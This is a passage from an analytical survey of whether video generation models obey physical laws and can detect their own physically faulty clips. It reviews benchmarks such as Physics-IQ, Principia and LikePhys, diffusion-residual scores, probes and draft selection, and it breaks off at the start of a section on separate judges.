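The Othello edits show that a network can use an internal model when it produces an output. A crude check based on this would flag any move to which the network gives a very low probability. This should catch most illegal moves in other people's games, because the network rarely gives them a high probability. But it would miss many of the network's own errors, because if the network's first choice is illegal, that move already has the highest probability and will pass the check.

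The closest these studies come to testing review is a seating puzzle that Vafa and colleagues gave to eight language models in 2024. Three people occupy three seats, and a list of statements narrows down who sits where. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" gives the same arrangement as "C is in seat 3 and A is two seats from C", so a model should accept the same further statements after either one.

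GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined the whole arrangement. But when two lists of statements left the same possibilities open, it accepted the same further statements after both lists only about 21% of the time. The best of the eight models tested, all now old, did so 53% of the time. Whenever a model accepted a statement after one list and rejected it after an equivalent one, at least one of those judgments was wrong. GPT-4's perfect score on the fully determined puzzles did not reveal these errors.

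## How often video generators break physical laws, and whether scale helps

Joseph and colleagues found physical information inside video encoders, which read clips. Generators produce clips, so researchers can measure how well their output obeys physical laws. The share of faulty clips is the base rate for error detection, and the higher it is, the more of the faulty clips a detector has to catch. Suppose 80% of a generator's clips are faulty and a detector wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The detector then has to catch almost 99% of the faulty clips for no more than 5% of the unflagged clips to be faulty. If only 5% of the generator's clips were faulty, a user could meet the same standard without a detector.

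A video generator with a high error rate may still be able to recognise its errors, just as many people who cannot draw a horse can tell when a drawing of one is wrong. Most physics benchmarks for video generators test only the videos they produce, not whether they can detect errors.

### Comparing generated clips with recordings

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) introduced Physics-IQ, a widely used benchmark, in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 short experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets, such as a row of dominoes toppling with a rubber duck in the middle. Each experiment was filmed twice from three angles, giving 396 eight-second videos. The generator receives the first three seconds, or just the last frame of that clip if it accepts only a single image, and has to produce the next five seconds. Most generators also get a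 written description of the scene.

A program then marks the pixels that change from one frame to the next, in both the real continuation and the generated one. The overlap is the number of pixels that change in both clips divided by the number that change in either. If 100 pixels change in each clip and 50 of them coincide, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The program calculates the overlap for where anything moves at any time (SP), for where things move at each moment (ST), and for how much movement there is in each place (WS). A fourth measure, MSE, is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two clips.

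Real experiments never repeat exactly. Even two takes of the same experiment had an average SP overlap of only 0.68, so the score measures each generator against the second take. With an asterisk for the value between two real takes, the formula is:

score = 100 × [⅓ (SP/SP\* + ST/ST\* + WS/WS\*) − (MSE − MSE\*)]

Motamed and colleagues tested eight model versions, all now old, on a scale where 100 means that a generated video matches a real recording as closely as a second take does. The best, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0. Viewers who compared a real clip with a generated one judged the generated clip more physically plausible in 3 of 200 trials. Some clips were successful, such as VideoPoet's clip of a brush smearing paint across glass. But Runway's Gen 3, given a scene in which a burning match was about to enter water, generated a candle that appeared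 from nowhere and lit.

Motamed and colleagues conclude that physical understanding is "unrelated to visual realism". To measure realism, they showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated clips and asked which one was generated. It identified Sora's clips 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and clips from one version of Google's Lumiere 87% of the time. Models with more realistic clips tended to have lower physics scores (r = −0.46), but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.249). With eight data points, only a correlation stronger than about ±0.7 would be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

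The correlation is negative only because of Sora. Without it, the published scores give about +0.2. Sora also lost marks for cutting between shots, which is a failure to follow instructions and not a physical error. The results do support the weaker conclusion that looking realistic is poor evidence that a clip's physics is right.

The study opens with the question of whether a machine can understand the world without interacting with it. A model trained only on videos never observes the effects of its own interventions, so it may be unable to tell causes from coincidences. Physics-IQ can't settle this question because the study did not compare these generators with a model that had learned by acting. Their low scores might equally be due to too little data or the wrong kind of training.

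### What an audit changed

Some of the lost marks have little to do with physics. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 videos used as the standard for comparison and found 69 with unclear prompts. One prompt mentioned a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but gave no indication of the ball's speed, so a clip in which the ball stopped short was a reasonable answer. In 59 videos, something irrelevant moved, such as the mechanical grabber that released a falling object, and generators lost marks for failing to predict that movement.

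Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts, froze the irrelevant parts of the recordings, and changed the formula so that every experiment counts equally. They say they refined 57.6% of the samples, but their counts, with 20 videos in both groups, imply 54.5%. They then tested six newer models on both versions of the benchmark.

| Model | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
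| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Four of the 15 pairs of models swapped order. Rädsch and colleagues report a Kendall's τ of 0.46. This is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The new order is also fragile, because Wan 2.2, the only model that did worse with the rewritten prompts, would have tied with Grok at 34.8 with the old ones. The audit matters more for judging which model is ahead than for judging how good they all are, since none reached 36 on either version.

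Sora 2's score also fell over time. With the original prompts and scoring, a single run in October 2025 scored 42.8, which would have put it at the top of the table. A run in December scored 13.5, and the average in April 2026 was 12.7. The cause is unclear. Unwanted camera movement probably explains part of the low score, because rewritten prompts that describe a fixed camera more carefully doubled it to 25.3. A detector calibrated to Sora 2's error rate in October would have been using the wrong base rate by December.

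By June 2026, the highest score on the original Physics-IQ benchmark was 62.6. The three overlaps were 66%, 64% and 60% of those between two real takes, and the difference in pixels lowered the score by another 0.3 points. The top-scoring system, part of a line of research built on V-JEPA 2, uses a separate world model to steer a generator as it produces a video. This is some evidence that a model trained on recorded video can help catch physical errors. However, Rädsch and colleagues point out that developers now optimise their systems for Physics-IQ, which makes a high score less informative.

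### Two objects in the same clip

Physics-IQ treats one recorded outcome as correct, so a generator scores lower if its dominoes fall in a different but equally possible way. In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor and colleagues avoid this problem by testing a relation that must hold between two objects whatever else happens in the clip.

They chose pairs of objects because a single object is hard to measure. A ball dropped from height h lands after a time t, where h = ½gt². To check this in a generated clip, a program would have to convert pixels into metres and frames into seconds, and no real camera exists whose settings could supply the conversion. A ball that seems to fall too slowly may just be part of a bigger scene or a slow-motion shot. If two balls fall at the same distance from the camera, the unknown conversions cancel:

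h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)²

A ball dropped from four times the height should therefore take twice as long to land, whatever the scale or frame rate.

The benchmark covers falling, bouncing, sliding, rolling, projectiles, collisions, pendulums and springs. Thozhiyoor and colleagues filmed 401 real scenes under tightly controlled conditions. For the rolling test, for instance, they made a solid plastic cylinder and a hollow aluminium one whose mass, height and radius matched to within 5%. They edited some of the opening frames to vary the surroundings, which brought the total to 529. Each generator received an opening frame and a prompt, and software tracked the objects in the resulting clip.

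For most of the tests, F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, such as the arrival times of the two blocks on their ramps. The score is:

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

If one block takes 2 seconds and the other takes 3, S = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. That looks high for a clip in which one block takes 50% longer than the other when both should take the same time. The score for projectiles and collisions is cruder. It is the share of clips in which the distances are in the right order. Real recordings score between 0.88 and 1.00 on the eight phenomena.

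| Generator | Overall | Sliding blocks | Rolling cylinders | Falling balls | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.419 | 0.709 | 0.729 | 0.540 | 0.017 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.409 | 0.852 | 0.784 | 0.295 | 0.054 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.379 | 0.387 | 0.669 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.205 | 0.307 | 0.470 | 0.220 | 0.067 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.199 | 0.319 | 0.171 | 0.365 | 0.015 |
| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.148 | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.378 | 0.074 |

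All six generators score about 0.8 on VBench, a standard benchmark of visual quality, so VBench doesn't show these differences. Google DeepMind advertises Gemini Omni as having an intuitive understanding of gravity, but Omni did worse on falling balls than Google's older Veo 3.1.

These scores are not the share of clips that obey the law. A clip scores 0 if its objects do not even move in roughly the right direction, and such clips must be common. Otherwise, Cosmos-2.5-2B's score of 0.044 for rolling cylinders would mean that one cylinder typically took more than 40 times as long as the other, after allowing for their shapes. Thozhiyoor and colleagues show a clip in which neither cylinder moves. A low average therefore combines two kinds of failure, one much easier to detect than the other. Anyone can see that a block has stayed at the top of its ramp, but noticing a wrong arrival time requires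 a comparison.

The highest scores may also overstate how well the generators model physics. A model that gives both blocks the same motion gets full marks for sliding, without representing anything about mass or friction. Giving both cylinders the same motion earns at least 0.93 for rolling, because a hollow cylinder should arrive only slightly later than a solid one. For falling, the score is only 0.67 if one ball starts twice as high as the other and they land together. The three strongest generators did better on rolling than on falling, and two of them also did better on sliding than on falling, as we would expect if they tended to copy one object's motion to the other.

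The method assumes a fixed camera, but the camera sometimes moves in generated videos even when the prompt specifies a fixed one. To test the effect, Thozhiyoor and colleagues added artificial camera movement to their real recordings. Panning left by 10% cut the projectile score from 1.00 to 0.42 but changed the other seven scores by less than 0.04. Camera movement could therefore explain some of the poor results for projectiles, but not poor results for the other seven.

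### Asking people whether a clip looks right

Other benchmarks use human judges, who can assess scenes too complicated for an equation. VideoPhy-2, which Hritik Bansal and colleagues released in 2025, uses prompts about 200 everyday actions. People rate whether each clip matches its prompt and whether it follows physical common sense. On the harder prompts, only 22% of the best model's clips did well on both. This comes closer to measuring how often models break physical laws than the Physics-IQ and *Principia* scores do, but a clip with perfect physics could still fail by showing the wrong action.

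Thozhiyoor and colleagues object that plausibility is subjective and that a convincing clip can still be physically wrong. Raters might well judge the ramp clip plausible, since each block looks fine by itself. Human ratings therefore probably miss some errors and may understate the true error rate.

PhyWorldBench, published by Jing Gu and colleagues in 2025, includes prompts that deliberately ask for broken physics. These help to distinguish generators that have learned physical laws from those that have only learned what usually happens. The second kind might show an apple falling to the ground even when the prompt asks for it to fall upwards. A generator that represents gravity separately from the rest of the scene should be better able to reverse gravity and leave everything else unchanged. Such prompts also complicate error detection, because a checker that looked only at the clip would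 flag the upward-falling apple even though the user asked for it.

### Whether larger models do better

In both model families that Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model scored higher overall on physical consistency, although they say that increasing a network's size does not improve it. Wan2.2's score doubled from 0.205 to 0.419, with gains on seven of the eight phenomena and a loss only on collisions, where every generator scores close to zero. Cosmos-2.5's score rose from 0.148 to 0.199, with gains on five phenomena. Its largest loss was on bouncing, where the score fell from 0.27 to 0.18.

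The results show that a larger model does not always score higher. Cosmos-2.5-14B scored slightly lower than Wan2.2-5B, although it is almost three times as large and took 74 minutes to generate a clip, compared with 7 minutes for the smaller model. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the two Wan models differ in frame rate as well as size.

Progress on Physics-IQ also suggests that scale helps. In the original study, the best score among models that start from a single image was 22.8, for Runway's Gen 3. Wan 2.2 later reached 35.4 with the same prompts and scoring. Newer models have more parameters, but they also use different data and training methods, so scale may not explain all of the improvement.

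In the 2024 study *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Bingyi Kang and colleagues separated the effect of scale from the effect of what the training data covered. They trained video diffusion models from scratch on simulated clips of simple shapes that moved steadily, collided or flew in an arc, so they knew exactly which sizes and speeds the models had seen. For new clips within that range, larger models and more data brought the errors close to zero. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as high, and scaling hardly reduced them. Scaling did help with new combinations of familiar objects, provided the training data covered enough different combinations.

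Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the most similar training clip instead of learning a general rule. They tested which attributes determined similarity by setting one against another. After training on red balls and blue squares, for example, a model shown a blue ball tended to turn it into a blue square, so colour mattered more than shape. Colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and shape. A generator that works like this would be bad at checking the ramp clip, because it would rely on clips with similar-looking blocks, and a block's colour doesn't affect when it should arrive.

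Motamed and colleagues cite this study as a sign that video models can acquire physical laws with enough data. The results within the training range fit that reading, but the models failed outside it, which suggests they had not learned a general law. But Kang and colleagues used small models and a simple world. A commercial generator learns from a far wider range of speeds, sizes and objects, so fewer of its users' requests will fall outside that range. Scale could therefore make errors rare in ordinary scenes even if the model never learns a general rule. Most of the remaining errors would then occur in unusual scenes, where the model's estimate of what is normal is least reliable.

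### Choosing the right law and following it

A video generator can produce a physically wrong clip because it misinterprets the scene, applies the wrong law, or fails to follow a law it has learned, and the clip alone doesn't show which. *Apple-π* (2026) tests for these failures separately with 400 cases from classical mechanics, 243 simulated and 157 real. The opening frame has labels for quantities such as mass, angle and speed next to the objects they describe.

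The generator has to copy the labels and pick out the relevant objects, then identify the law and predict the scene at a given moment, and finally generate the whole motion. It answers every question with a video. To choose between four formulas, for instance, it has to fade the scene to white, leaving only the letter of its choice, the formula, and the formula with the numbers filled in. One wrong option is a real law that shares some of the same symbols, and another is a made-up formula. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the written answers, and a program compares the generated motion with what the law predicts.

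| Model | Copying labels | Choosing the law | Generating the motion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (video) | 0.597 | 0.478 | 0.315 | 0.473 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 (video) | 0.923 | 0.001 | 0.201 | 0.373 |
| Veo 3.1 (video) | 0.408 | 0.325 | 0.160 | 0.313 |
| GPT Image 2 (images) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.406 | 0.704 |
| Nano Banana 2 (images) | 0.934 | 0.841 | 0.405 | 0.699 |

Seedance 2.0 was the best video model, but two image generators that also process language did much better. Their advantage was smallest on motion, where the comparison is uneven because the image generators only had to draw a few key frames. VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan 2.2 with extra training on reasoning tasks, copied labels almost perfectly but hardly ever gave an acceptable formula. SenseNova-U1, the only model that *Apple-π* tested both with and without explicit reasoning, scored 0.36 either way.

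*Apple-π* describes a bottleneck in which each stage is harder than the one before. The stages use different measures, though, so scores of 0.8 for a formula and 0.4 for a trajectory don't by themselves show that the trajectory was harder. The individual failures are more persuasive. In one clip, the model preserved an arrow showing an object's initial velocity and kept track of the object, but it didn't use the arrow to set the object's direction and sent it the wrong way.

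This gap could help with error detection. GPT Image 2 usually picks the right law, so it may have a standard for checking motion that it cannot generate correctly. The test also shows that a video generator can write an answer in its frames, so one that accepts a whole clip as input could, in principle, write a verdict on one of its own clips. But *Apple-π* did not ask for verdicts, and choosing the right formula from four options does not show that a model can notice when a finished clip violates it.

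### Recognising a violation

*Principia* also tests whether vision-language models, though not the generators themselves, can recognize physical violations. Thozhiyoor and colleagues used a physics simulator to make clips that break each of the eight relations, such as one in which a lighter weight stretches a spring further than a heavier one. They did not use faulty clips from video generators, because these often contain visual glitches that could reveal the answer. They mixed the simulated violations with physically correct clips and asked four models to pass or fail each clip on its physics.

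| Model | Overall accuracy | Sliding blocks | Rolling cylinders | Springs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.661 | 0.840 | 0.465 | 0.895 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.517 | 0.843 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.541 | 0.642 | 0.427 | 0.535 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.427 | 0.587 |

The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 3 Flash. Thozhiyoor and colleagues take this to suggest that the problem is the models' architecture rather than their size. Four models are weak evidence for that, especially as the results vary so much between phenomena. Gemini 3 Flash was right about 84% of the clips of sliding blocks, so a model with no body can notice that kind of error at least some of the time. The prompts were also brief. In the one for the ramps, the researchers told the model to check the sliding and that the blocks were of the same material,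 but did not suggest timing them.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which errors these models would make as detectors. If half the clips were faulty, an accuracy of 66% could mean that Gemini 3 Flash caught 32% of the faulty clips with no false alarms, or that it caught all of them and wrongly flagged 68% of the fault-free ones. In the first case, a user could trust its flags but couldn't assume that an unflagged clip was free of faults. In the second, any unflagged clip would be fault-free, but many of the flags would be wrong.

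## Whether a video generator can tell its own faulty videos from sound ones

Thozhiyoor and colleagues asked four models to pass or fail clips, but these models were separate from the generators that made the clips. A pure video generator cannot give a verdict in words, but researchers can measure how well it predicts a clip, and some treat that measurement as its verdict.

### The residual test

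The measurement is the residual, the generator's error when it predicts the noise ε that a program has added to a finished clip x₀. The program squares the difference between the true noise and the prediction ε̂, repeats this with fresh noise at several noise levels t, and averages the results:

R(x₀) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖²

The noisy clip alone doesn't show which part of each value is noise, so the network has to rely on what it has learned about clean videos. It estimates the noise more accurately when the clip resembles those videos.

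A toy case makes this exact. Suppose a clip were a single number x₀, the gap between the two blocks' arrival times, and that in the training data this gap followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With clip and noise in equal parts (ᾱ_t = ½), the best possible predictor has an expected squared error of:

(1 + x₀²) / 4

A clip with no gap has a residual of 0.25, and one with a gap of 3 has a residual of 2.5. In this case, a low residual means precisely that the clip is probable given the training data. The calculation uses no law of motion. If the training gaps had centred on 3, the clip with a gap of 3 would have had the residual of 0.25.

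A real clip consists of millions of numbers, and the arrival gap affects few of them. Texture, lighting and the amount of movement also change the residual. To isolate the effect of physics, a researcher needs two clips that are otherwise identical.

### Matched clips from a simulator

Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, built such pairs with a simulator. They covered 12 scenarios, each in ten variations, and gave the valid and invalid clips the same camera, lighting and objects. In the invalid clips of a block on a ramp, for example, the block hovers, jitters, changes size or jumps partway down. They added the same noise to both clips at ten noise levels and compared the residuals. Their error measure is the share of pairs in which the invalid clip's residual is no higher than the valid clip's. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 0%.

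The table shows six of the 12 generators they tested.

| Generator | Block on a ramp | Pendulum | Cube hits a pyramid of balls | Waving cloth | Average of 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 65% | 52% | 61% | 79% | 60.8% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 62% | 65% | 83% | 81% | 49.8% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 60% | 63% | 83% | 81% | 48.2% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 67% | 20% | 40% | 33% | 48.0% |
| Wan2.1-14B | 62% | 13% | 43% | 34% | 43.8% |
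| Hunyuan T2V | 25% | 22% | 50% | 77% | 43.6% |

Even the best average result is close to chance, although some models did well in particular scenarios. Larger Wan2.1 models did better, but the larger CogVideoX model did slightly worse than the smaller one, which contradicts Yuan and colleagues' report that larger models consistently do better. Longer clips reduced the error for most models, while the wording of the prompt made little difference.

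Averaged over all 12 models, the error was 42% for shadows, 48% for fluids, 52% for rigid objects and 56% for cloth. Yuan and colleagues describe fluids as the hardest domain, but in these averages of their published scores, the error was higher for rigid objects and cloth.

The errors well above 50% are the most informative. For waving cloth, eight of the 12 models had an error of at least 77%, so for those models the impossible clip usually had the lower residual. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion is sometimes visually simpler. In one of their invalid clips, parts of the cloth freeze, and a frozen cloth is easier to predict than a fluttering one. A user could reverse the verdict for waving cloth, but only after learning from labelled clips that it is usually wrong.

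The residual is an unreliable measure even of how typical a video is, because it also depends on how simple the video is. Hardly any recorded video shows a block jumping down a ramp, so a good measure of typicality would flag that clip without using any physics, but the residual often doesn't.

Yuan and colleagues also asked people to rate the physics of 120 clips from each generator. The generators' ranking by these ratings agreed moderately with their ranking by residual error (Kendall's τ = 0.44, or about 72% of pairs in the same order if there are no ties). Generators with lower error therefore tend to make more plausible videos. This does not show that any generator can tell which of its own videos are faulty. The matched pairs don't show this either, because all their clips came from a simulator.

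### Real recordings against the generator's own failures

*Proprio* (Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to self-detection, using a refined residual as its score. It uses only intermediate noise levels, because light noise hides too little of the clip and heavy noise erases its distinctive details. For ordinary models, it gives more weight to noise levels at which the residual is stable. It can also focus on the moving parts of the picture, since still backgrounds reveal little about physics.

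A check paired each of 45 real recordings from Physics-IQ with a physically faulty clip from the generator TurboWan2.2. Some of the faulty clips came from prompts for a specific impossibility, and others were clear failures picked from several generated clips. TurboWan2.2's residual was lower for the real recording in 37 of the 45 pairs, or 82.2%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%.

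This is much better than any average in *LikePhys*, but the two clips in each pair differ in more than physics. One came from a camera and the other from a generator, so they may also differ in fine texture, sharpness and small flickers, which could inflate the 82%. Hassan and colleagues chose pairs that looked alike where possible, which reduces these differences but can't remove them. A generator might also predict its own output easily, in which case 82% would understate how well the residual detects bad physics.

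To settle the direction of the bias, the researchers could pair the same recordings with physically sound clips from TurboWan2.2. If the real recording still had the lower residual about 80% of the time, the test would be detecting generated video rather than faulty physics. A better control would leave out the recordings and compare sound and faulty clips that the same generator made from the same prompt and opening frame, labeled by people who had not seen the scores.

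### Choosing and refining drafts

In their main experiments, Hassan and colleagues did compare clips from the same generator, producing 16 drafts for each prompt and keeping the one with the lowest score. Compared with choosing a draft at random, this raised the Physics-IQ score from 31.3 to 35.1 for TurboWan2.2, from 29.5 to 32.5 for Wan2.2-5B, and from 31.6 to 35.1 for HunyuanVideo 1.5. WMReward, a rival scorer built on V-JEPA 2, did almost as well on all three generators.

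They also used the score to refine a clip. A program makes ten small adjustments to the random noise from which the clip starts, each intended to lower the residual, while the generator's parameters stay fixed. Refinement alone raised TurboWan2.2 from 32.2 to 35.8. Combining it with a choice among eight drafts gave their best result, 37.5.

These gains show that the residual carries some information about physics, but they are small compared with the remaining gap to 100, the score a second take of the same experiment would get. Either the 16 drafts mostly share the same faults, or selecting by the residual fails to pick the better ones. Picking the best draft by its benchmark score would show how much improvement was available.

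Results on VideoPhy-2 are less clear. On its harder prompts, choosing among four drafts and refining raised the share of TurboWan2.2 clips that passed on physical common sense from 45.6% to 55.0%, but the share that also matched the prompt rose only from 19.4% to 21.1%. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that a clip less likely to violate physics may simplify the action the user asked for. For example, a clip of a juggler just holding the balls could pass on physics without matching a prompt that asked for juggling.

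To test whether the score was just favouring clips with little movement, the researchers compared chosen and random clips with similar amounts of motion. On Physics-IQ, the chosen clips scored about 7 points higher among those with the least and the most motion, but no higher among those with a moderate amount. On VideoPhy-2, the chosen clips scored 11 points higher among those with the least motion, but 1.4 points lower among those with the most. So a bias towards still clips doesn't explain all of the improvement, though the method may help least when there is a lot of motion.

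People also judged 64 pairs of clips, giving 330 responses. They found the clip with the lower residual more physically plausible in 67.3% of comparisons between drafts, and the refined clip more plausible than the original in 66.7%. The comparisons between drafts paired a low-residual clip with a high-residual one rather than a random one, so 67.3% is an optimistic estimate of how often a user would notice an improvement over an ordinary draft.

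### Verdicts on single clips

Someone deciding whether to trust a finished clip needs to know how well the residual separates faulty clips from sound ones across all of a generator's output. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) measured this for three generators, using clips that people had labelled for physical common sense. They also trained a small classifier, which they call a verifier, on each generator's hidden states.

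| Generator | AUC of the residual | AUC of the trained verifier | Labelled clips in the test, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.554 | 0.684 | 51 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.488 | 0.660 | 260 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 0.627 | 0.657 | 89 |

For CogVideoX-5B, the residual was no better than guessing, well below the 82% from the hand-picked pairs. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a video generator's own signal identifies its faulty clips. But Tang and colleagues used the plain residual, and focusing on moving regions, as Hassan and colleagues did, might improve it.

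The verifier did better, but the reported figures probably overstate its performance. Tang and colleagues used the test clips to decide when to stop training and which layer of the generator to read, which tends to inflate the result. With about 51 clips, the score of 0.684 also has a margin of error of roughly ±0.16. The verifier is less of a self-check than the residual, because people supplied its examples of good and bad physics.

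A further experiment suggests that such classifiers learn features partly specific to the source of the videos. Tang and colleagues passed clips from seven other generators through CogVideoX-2B and trained linear probes on its hidden states. When they trained and tested a probe on clips from the same source, its AUC ranged from 0.534 for Pika to 0.712 for LaVie, with a mean of 0.611. When they trained it on one source and tested it on another, the mean fell to 0.538.

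The drop suggests that the probes mostly learned how each generator tends to fail. A probe that had found a general sign of broken physics should do almost as well on videos from a different generator. Poor picture quality doesn't seem to explain the remaining signal, because removing the part of the hidden states that tracked a general quality score barely changed the results. But that score was coarse and could have missed some visual flaws. A verifier that recognises one generator's typical errors may be good enough for a company checking only that generator, but only until a new version fails in different ways.

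### Information that the residual leaves unused

Probes do much better on simple simulated events. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) used clips in which, for example, an object vanishes behind a screen or changes shape while hidden. They ran each generator's procedure backwards from the finished clip to noise and trained linear probes on the hidden states along the way. On the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks, probes on the small Wan-1.3B model classified 81% of single clips correctly, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. On the more realistic IntPhys 2, which has moving cameras, accuracy fell to between about 55% and 68% for every model.

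According to Tang and colleagues, Punzo and colleagues (2026) also found that linear probes can read plausibility from a diffusion model's hidden states.

The residual gives a very different result on the same kind of clip. When Yuan and colleagues tested it on IntPhys, Wan2.1-14B had an error rate of 51%, no better than guessing, even though the test compares two matched clips, which is easier than judging one. Hunyuan had the lowest error rate, 30.5%. So a generator can contain information about whether an event is possible that barely affects how well it predicts noise. In the terms used earlier for world models, the information is present but the review doesn't use it.

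Esmati and colleagues make the stronger claim that the generator's denoising network creates this information, because probes on the compressed clip, before it enters the network, scored only 50%. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, disputes this kind of inference. Linear probes also fail on the compressed clips of Wan 2.1, but the same information becomes readable after one fixed nonlinear step. The network may therefore make the information easier to read without adding any.

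Ghorbani also tested models that generate human movement, for which a program can calculate the physics of each intermediate estimate exactly. When the probes on both were equally well tuned, the hidden layers contained little more information about balance and flight than the models' own estimates of the finished movement. Uneven tuning had accounted for most of the larger difference seen at first. One model's layers did hold some extra information about physics early in the process, but it faded as the movement took shape. These results weaken the idea that a generator holds information about a clip's faults that is missing from its output, but they leave open the more practical question of whether a detector can read the fault at all.

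Esmati and colleagues caution that a successful probe does not show that a model represents physical laws. Their benchmark clips also did not come from the generators, so the 81% figure is weak evidence of how well a probe would catch the generators' own mistakes.

### Choosing a draft and certifying one

A detector with an AUC of 0.66 is poor, but it can still improve a generator's output. If one of two videos is sound and the other faulty, it ranks them correctly 66% of the time. When both are sound or both are faulty, the choice makes no difference. If half of all videos are faulty, generating two and keeping the one with the better score raises the share of sound videos from 50% to 58% (¼ + ½ × 0.66).

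The benefit grows with the number of drafts. The table is based on the assumptions that the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for sound clips and one for faulty ones, with an AUC of 0.66, and that each draft is sound or faulty independently of the others. The last row shows the result when the same detector is used to certify single clips, with a cutoff strict enough to catch 90% of the faulty ones.

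| Share of clips that are sound | If half of all drafts are faulty | If 80% of drafts are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random draft | 50% | 20% |
| Best-scoring of 4 drafts | about 64% | about 30% |
| Best-scoring of 16 drafts | about 74% | about 40% |
| Drafts that pass the strict cutoff | about 71% | about 38% |

Choosing among 16 drafts doubles the worse generator's share of sound clips, which is worthwhile if drafts take little compute, but most of the chosen clips are still faulty. Certification does no better, and it also rejects about 76% of the sound clips. Neither method helps much when someone needs to rely on a particular clip.

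Clips from a real generator are not independent, so choosing among them will usually help less than if they were. If a generator always makes the heavier block win, all 16 clips have the same fault and there is no sound one to choose.

Certifying clips with a fixed cutoff is also difficult because texture and movement affect the residual. Much of that effect cancels out when a program compares drafts from one prompt, since they show roughly the same scene, but a fixed cutoff has to work across different scenes. A faultless clip of a breaking wave is hard to predict and could easily have a higher residual than a clip of a book hovering motionless above a table. To certify clips, a developer would need to know what residual to expect from a faultless clip of each kind of scene.

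In Tang and colleagues' tests, choosing drafts with a verifier scored only slightly better than choosing at random. Their program started four drafts of each clip with CogVideoX-2B, dropped two partway through and one more later, and kept the remaining one. The average score on PhyGenBench, a set of 160 physics prompts, was 0.515 when the verifier decided which drafts to drop and 0.490 when the program dropped them at random.

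A draft picked at random from four independent drafts is no better on average than a single draft. The difference between the generator's published single-draft score of 0.370 and the 0.490 for a random pick therefore more likely comes from how the two studies generated or scored the clips. Tang and colleagues instead attribute much of the rise to having several drafts. Measured against the random pick, choosing with the verifier gained 0.025. With CogVideoX-5B, it gained 0.002.

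Steering did more for CogVideoX-5B, whose score rose from 0.363 to 0.496 when Tang and colleagues also used the verifier to adjust drafts during generation. On Wan2.1-14B, steering added nothing to the gain from selection. A verifier's signal can evidently help improve a clip even when it is too weak to approve one reliably.

### Typical and lawful

The main objection to the residual is that it is circular, because the test uses the generator's own standard even where that standard is false. In the toy case, if the training gaps had centred on 3, a correct clip would have a residual of 2.5 and the test would choose the faulty one. Better measurement, such as adding more noise levels or more drafts, would only make the test choose the faulty clip more consistently.

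The residual can flag an error that the generator's own training makes improbable, perhaps one caused by too few denoising steps, but not an error that the training makes probable. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover dynamics that the generator never learned. The modest gains on Physics-IQ are consistent with a mixture of both kinds of error, but nobody has measured the proportions.

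The opposite mistake is to flag a clip that is unusual but correct. One PhyGenBench prompt asks for oil poured out of a cup in a space station. The oil should form a floating blob, but in a clip that Tang and colleagues show, the unaided generator's oil fell as it would on Earth, which is how most footage of pouring liquid looks. The generator's noise predictions depend on the prompt, so the words "space station" could make floating oil seem more likely, provided the training data included enough footage from orbit. The prompt may not help with a physically correct event that is missing from the training data.

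Human labels can partly solve this problem, because a verifier trained on them can learn to reject errors that the generator scores as normal. But the labels can also be wrong, because many people expect heavier objects to slide or fall faster and might mark down a correct clip of the two blocks arriving together.

The *LikePhys* pairs cannot show whether the residual reflects physics or only familiarity, because their impossible clips are also unlike ordinary footage. To separate the two, a simulator could render pairs in which the lawful event is surprising and the unlawful one looks more ordinary. For example, one clip could show a spinning top that flips over and stands on its stem, and the other could show the same top gradually speeding up with nothing driving it. If the residual were lower for the lawful clip across many such pairs, with the amount of movement matched, the generator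 would have learned more than what usually happens.

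## Whether separate judges can spot physical errors in video

A video generator's own signals only weakly distinguish its physically correct clips from its faulty ones, so an alternative is to have a different model judge the clips. A separate judge can check clips from any generator, including commercial ones whose internal states are inaccessible. The judge is usually a vision-language model, but some researchers use a network that predicts what will happen next in the clip.

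### People and models watching the same clips

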